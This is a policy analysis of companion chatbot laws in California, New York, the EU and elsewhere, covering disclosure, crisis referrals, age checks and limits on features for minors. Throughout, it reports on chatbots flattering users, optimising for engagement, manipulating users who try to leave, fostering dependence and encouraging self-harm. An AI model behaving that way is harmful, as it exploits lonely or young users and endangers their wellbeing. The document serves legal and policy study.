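California's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Because this definition depends on what a system can do rather than how its maker advertises it, the law probably covers some general assistants too. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants.

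Operators must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also have a procedure to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, but not what happened to the users afterwards. The law also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, but does not define that term. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that companies may have to analyse and keep sensitive mental health information to comply.

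New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering users, asking unprompted questions about their feelings and discussing personal matters. Operators must try to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also remind users of every age that the companion is not human, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation.

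### Adam's Law in California

The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a stricter bill, would have banned companion chatbots for children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversations. The governor vetoed it that year because he feared it might amount to a total ban for minors. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure but dropped it after critics objected to bypassing the legislature, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

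California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. It uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for minors. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that many other states' protections apply only once an operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. California's approach removes most of the advantage a company could gain by not asking users their age.

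An operator that protects everyone would have to apply the default time limits to adults too, until it knew they were not children, so few operators of general assistants are likely to choose this route. An operator that excludes minors only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so.

From 1 July 2027, operators that admit minors must follow many more rules. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the default settings must turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Operators with effective safeguards may leave memory on for 16- and 17-year-olds. Only a parent with a linked account can change the defaults, so a teenager who hides the chatbot from their parents gets the strictest version, provided the company knows their age.

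Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from:

- expressing romantic interest in a child or claiming to have emotions
- claiming to understand the child because of their special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child should return often
- presenting a purchase as necessary to maintain the relationship
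- giving excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context

Several of these rules address behaviour that researchers have observed in companion apps. The June version of the flattery rule defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences with the main purpose or effect of optimising engagement, while the final version refers only to praise and flattery. A prosecutor can therefore rely on chat logs without proving why the company trained the model as it did. But the new wording is narrower in one respect, because agreeing with a teenager that life is hopeless is neither praise nor flattery.

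If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators must alert parents, but the law allows either response. The operator must alert the parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. The law withholds the alert about an imminent threat if it would put the child at risk of serious harm, which protects some teenagers with hostile families if the operator knows about the danger.

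Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess and reduce the risks to children. Brinsa (2026), in *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*, suggests that training that makes a chatbot warmer could count as a substantial modification. On that reading, an update like the sycophantic one OpenAI released in April 2025 would need a documented assessment first. This requirement comes closer than any other part of the law to regulating optimisation itself, but it would work only if the assessment included long conversations.

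Independent auditors must check compliance, and public prosecutors can sue. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue over violations of the rules on crisis referrals, parental notice, default settings and prohibited replies, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

Adam's Law may leave a gap in the special rules for known minors. It repeals those in SB 243, which required a break reminder every three hours and measures against sexually explicit content. The repeal appears to take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the replacement rules do.

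### New York bars twelve features

New York's governor signed the State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers almost any generative AI system that people can talk to and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. Tools for customer service, research or technical help are exempt if they cannot discuss anything else.

The law lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that minors may not have. They fall into four broad groups:

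- **Relationships and feelings:** suggesting that the chatbot is human or has human emotions, claiming a personal or professional relationship or a role of authority, presenting opinions or emotional appeals as its own, and any other simulation of companionship that the attorney general identifies.
- **Influence:** flattery or sycophancy, unprompted questions about the user's emotions, deceiving minors about the system's mechanical nature, and putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails.
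- **Personal information:** using what a minor said about their health, well-being or private life in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago.
- **Dangerous content:** promoting suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or drug abuse, encouraging secrecy or isolation, and producing sexually explicit material.

Only one of the twelve barred features mentions optimisation, and it applies only when engagement overrides a guardrail. A company may still tune a chatbot to retain users if it keeps its guardrails and avoids the other barred features.

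The law defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows is under 18. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written about an earlier version, argues that this definition conflicts with the requirement to check ages. Under the final text, operators cannot avoid the restrictions by not knowing a user's age. They may provide the features only if they have used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor, so an unchecked user must get the restricted version.

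Operators can accept a user's own statement about their age only if the user says they are a minor. They must offer more than one way to check age, including one that does not rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must normally delete the information used for the check immediately afterwards. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithms trained on it. The text does not specify whether each message, user or feature counts as a separate violation, which could greatly change the total penalty.

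| Law | Who has to comply | Main duty | Trigger | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots, by capability | Disclosure and crisis referral | User may be misled, or mentions suicide or self-harm | Injured users can sue |
| New York, 2025 law | Systems that simulate a lasting relationship | Regular disclosure and crisis referral | Use itself, or signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
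| California, Adam's Law | Companion chatbots, by capability | Age checks, protective defaults, limits on replies, risk assessments and audits | User is a minor or of unknown age | Public prosecutors and harmed families |
| New York, S9051B | Almost all general chatbots | No unsafe features | User is a minor or of unknown age | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |

### Does Europe's ban on exploitation reach companions?

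The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct legal test of exploitation. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

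Adolescents clearly meet the requirement of being vulnerable because of their age. In its guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission warns that systems simulating human emotion can foster unhealthy attachment in children and manipulate how long children use them.

Depression is harder to classify. The Act takes its definition of disability from an accessibility law, which covers long-term mental impairments that, together with other barriers, can hinder participation in society. Depression that has kept someone out of work for years could qualify, but a two-week episode probably would not. A PHQ-9 score of 10 or more does not show how long symptoms have lasted or whether they amount to a disability.

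Loneliness does not qualify by itself. Under the guidelines, it is not a specific social or economic situation, because anyone may experience it. A lonely person could still qualify for another reason, such as extreme poverty, but the system would have to exploit the vulnerability that came from their poverty.

A regulator would next have to show that the companion exploits the vulnerability. The ban applies even if the company did not intend the distortion, which helps the regulator when engagement optimisation produced a tactic that nobody planned. But if the tactic influences everyone equally, the company can argue that it isn't exploiting youth or disability. Evidence that vulnerable users are more susceptible or are treated differently would answer that argument, though such evidence is weak for depressed adults.

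The tactics companion apps use when people say goodbye show why distortion and harm need separate proof. These tactics clearly change users' behaviour, but delaying someone by a minute or two is not significant harm. A regulator would need evidence that they add up to lost sleep, isolation or worse. If a companion encouraged a teenager towards suicide, the harm would indisputably be severe, and the argument would be about whether the system was reasonably likely to cause it.

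Lonely adults might instead rely on Article 5(1)(a), which bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whether or not the person belongs to a vulnerable group. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The ban again requires significant harm. It might cover a companion that falsely claims it will suffer if the user leaves, but probably not one that is merely very pleasant to talk to.

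### Italy, Britain, Australia and China

In February 2023, Italy's privacy regulator used data protection law to order Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. In 2025, it fined Luka €5 million for processing data without a proper legal basis, giving users inadequate information and failing to verify their ages. These violations were much easier to prove than exploitation because the regulator didn't have to show that Replika had harmed anyone. Although the 2023 order also mentioned fragile adults, the age checks protect only children.

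Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots if, for example, they search the web, publish pornography or let users share characters and conversations. As passed in 2023, the Act left out some private conversations between one user and a chatbot. In February 2026, the government promised to extend the Act's rules on illegal content to all chatbots. The change would cover content that illegally encourages suicide, but not lawful replies that make a user dependent.

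Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to check users' ages before exposing them to sexually explicit conversations or material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Breaches can lead to penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

The draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 offered dependent adults much more protection. Providers of human-like AI would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction, and prompt a break after two hours of continuous use. The rules would also ban providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce dependence. That ban would help lonely people without identifying them, whereas the duty to assess emotions would require companies to monitor everyone, using detectors that are especially poor at recognising loneliness.

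### Federal action in the United States

Congress has largely left the regulation of companion chatbots to the states, which *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse, October 2026) describes as legislating in place of the federal government. The best-known federal proposal on these chatbots is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbot companies to verify ages, and make it a crime to knowingly offer minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct or encourage suicide.

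In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test their chatbots for harm, particularly to children and teenagers. The companies included OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Character Technologies. The commission issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, so they do not accuse any company of breaking the law. The answers could still be valuable, because companies do not normally publish what they optimise their models for or what they know about the users who stay longest.

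### What a lonely adult gets

A depressed or lonely adult who never mentions suicide gets some disclosure that the chatbot is artificial, plus whatever protection general consumer and product liability law provides. California's and New York's bans on flattery do not apply once the company has established that the user is an adult. A companion chatbot may beg a grieving 40-year-old not to log off, although it may not tell a 17-year-old that it has feelings.

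The early version of SB 243 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other techniques for increasing engagement among users of all ages. In another analysis, the California Legislature warned that tactics that draw users back can amount to emotional manipulation of lonely or isolated people and deepen their dependence. The final law contains no general restriction on such techniques. According to the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), the Assembly's amendments "significantly narrow" the bill and remove outside audits.

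Legislators have practical reasons to begin with minors. Courts give states more room to protect children than to overrule adults' choices, and age is much easier to establish than loneliness. In the United States, a presidential executive order discourages states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempts child safety. JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors because of this exemption.

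The evidence does not justify so sharp a division between minors and adults. JCOTS found documented emotional harm in both groups, and only limited research on minors. The committee that examined Adam's Law cited a study in which AI systems endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than humans did. In the same study, a single sycophantic conversation made people less willing to repair a quarrel. The committee stressed that the harm extended beyond vulnerable people, but the resulting rule on flattery protects only minors.

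JCOTS recommends reducing extreme harm for all users and regulating design features instead of content. States could begin by extending to adults some of California's rules for minors, such as those against discouraging breaks or presenting purchases as necessary to keep a relationship. Other rules should probably still apply only to minors, because many adults knowingly choose romantic role-play.

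### Free speech and vague terms

Critics can challenge these laws under the First Amendment's protection of speech. If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually require it to serve a compelling purpose and be narrowly written. In 2011, the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the research showed at most a correlation between the games and aggression. The ruling is an awkward precedent for chatbot laws, since JCOTS itself acknowledges that there is little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population.

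States can reply that chatbot output may not be protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge declined in 2025 to hold that it was at that early stage of the case. But she also allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech, so the ruling leaves open whether the output is protected.

States can also argue that they are regulating a product's design. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds stand. It blocked a rule that hid the number of likes from minors by default, because that rule probably restricted speech based on its content. By analogy, time limits and bans on push notifications seem more likely to survive a legal challenge than bans on flattery or personal opinions. However, courts may treat a chatbot's own words differently from a social media feed.

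Vagueness is a separate objection, because people must be able to tell what a law forbids. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, told LaCasse that New York's law does not make clear what separates ordinary responsiveness from prohibited behaviour. This is a serious problem with the law's rule against flattery, which contains no qualification, so a chatbot that tells a pupil "that's a brilliant question" may be breaking it.

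California's wording is more defensible. Operators need only take reasonable measures, and the rule covers only excessive praise that is disproportionate to the context. One gushing reply would probably not violate it. Companies already test their models for sycophancy and emotional reliance, so they can't plausibly claim the terms are meaningless. New York's attorney general could reduce the uncertainty by issuing rules with examples.

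### Age checks and the loss of helpful support

Age checks burden adults who want to discuss depression privately. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify users' ages, accepting some burden on adults to protect children. States will cite that decision, but it concerned sexual material that they may lawfully keep from minors, whereas most of what people discuss with a chatbot is lawful at any age. New York's deletion rule and its alternative to government identification reduce the burden but do not remove it.

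Businesses object that broad rules will deprive young people of useful tools. According to The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026), the technology group Tech:NYC warns that New York's law could restrict tutoring, homework help and career advice. That risk depends partly on how the law is interpreted. A tutor that explains algebra without flattery would be lawful, but the ban on implying a "professional relationship" might stop it from presenting itself as a tutor. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the March version of California's bill an important step but opposed it without amendments. OpenAI supported the final version.

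The most serious harm may be to teenagers in trouble. New York's rule on personal information has no express exception for safety. If a 15-year-old told a chatbot on Monday that she had stopped eating, the chatbot apparently could not use that information when she mentioned feeling faint on Wednesday. The ban on unprompted emotional questions might also stop it from asking how she was. Chatbots already miss warning signs that appear gradually, and the rule on personal information could make them miss more.

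New York had reason to restrict this memory, because it also helps a companion build attachment and exploit private fears. California's law gives much the same protection but excludes information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" from its definition of memory. New York's attorney general can issue rules, and should use them to allow the same exception if the statute permits one. If it doesn't, the legislature should add the exception.
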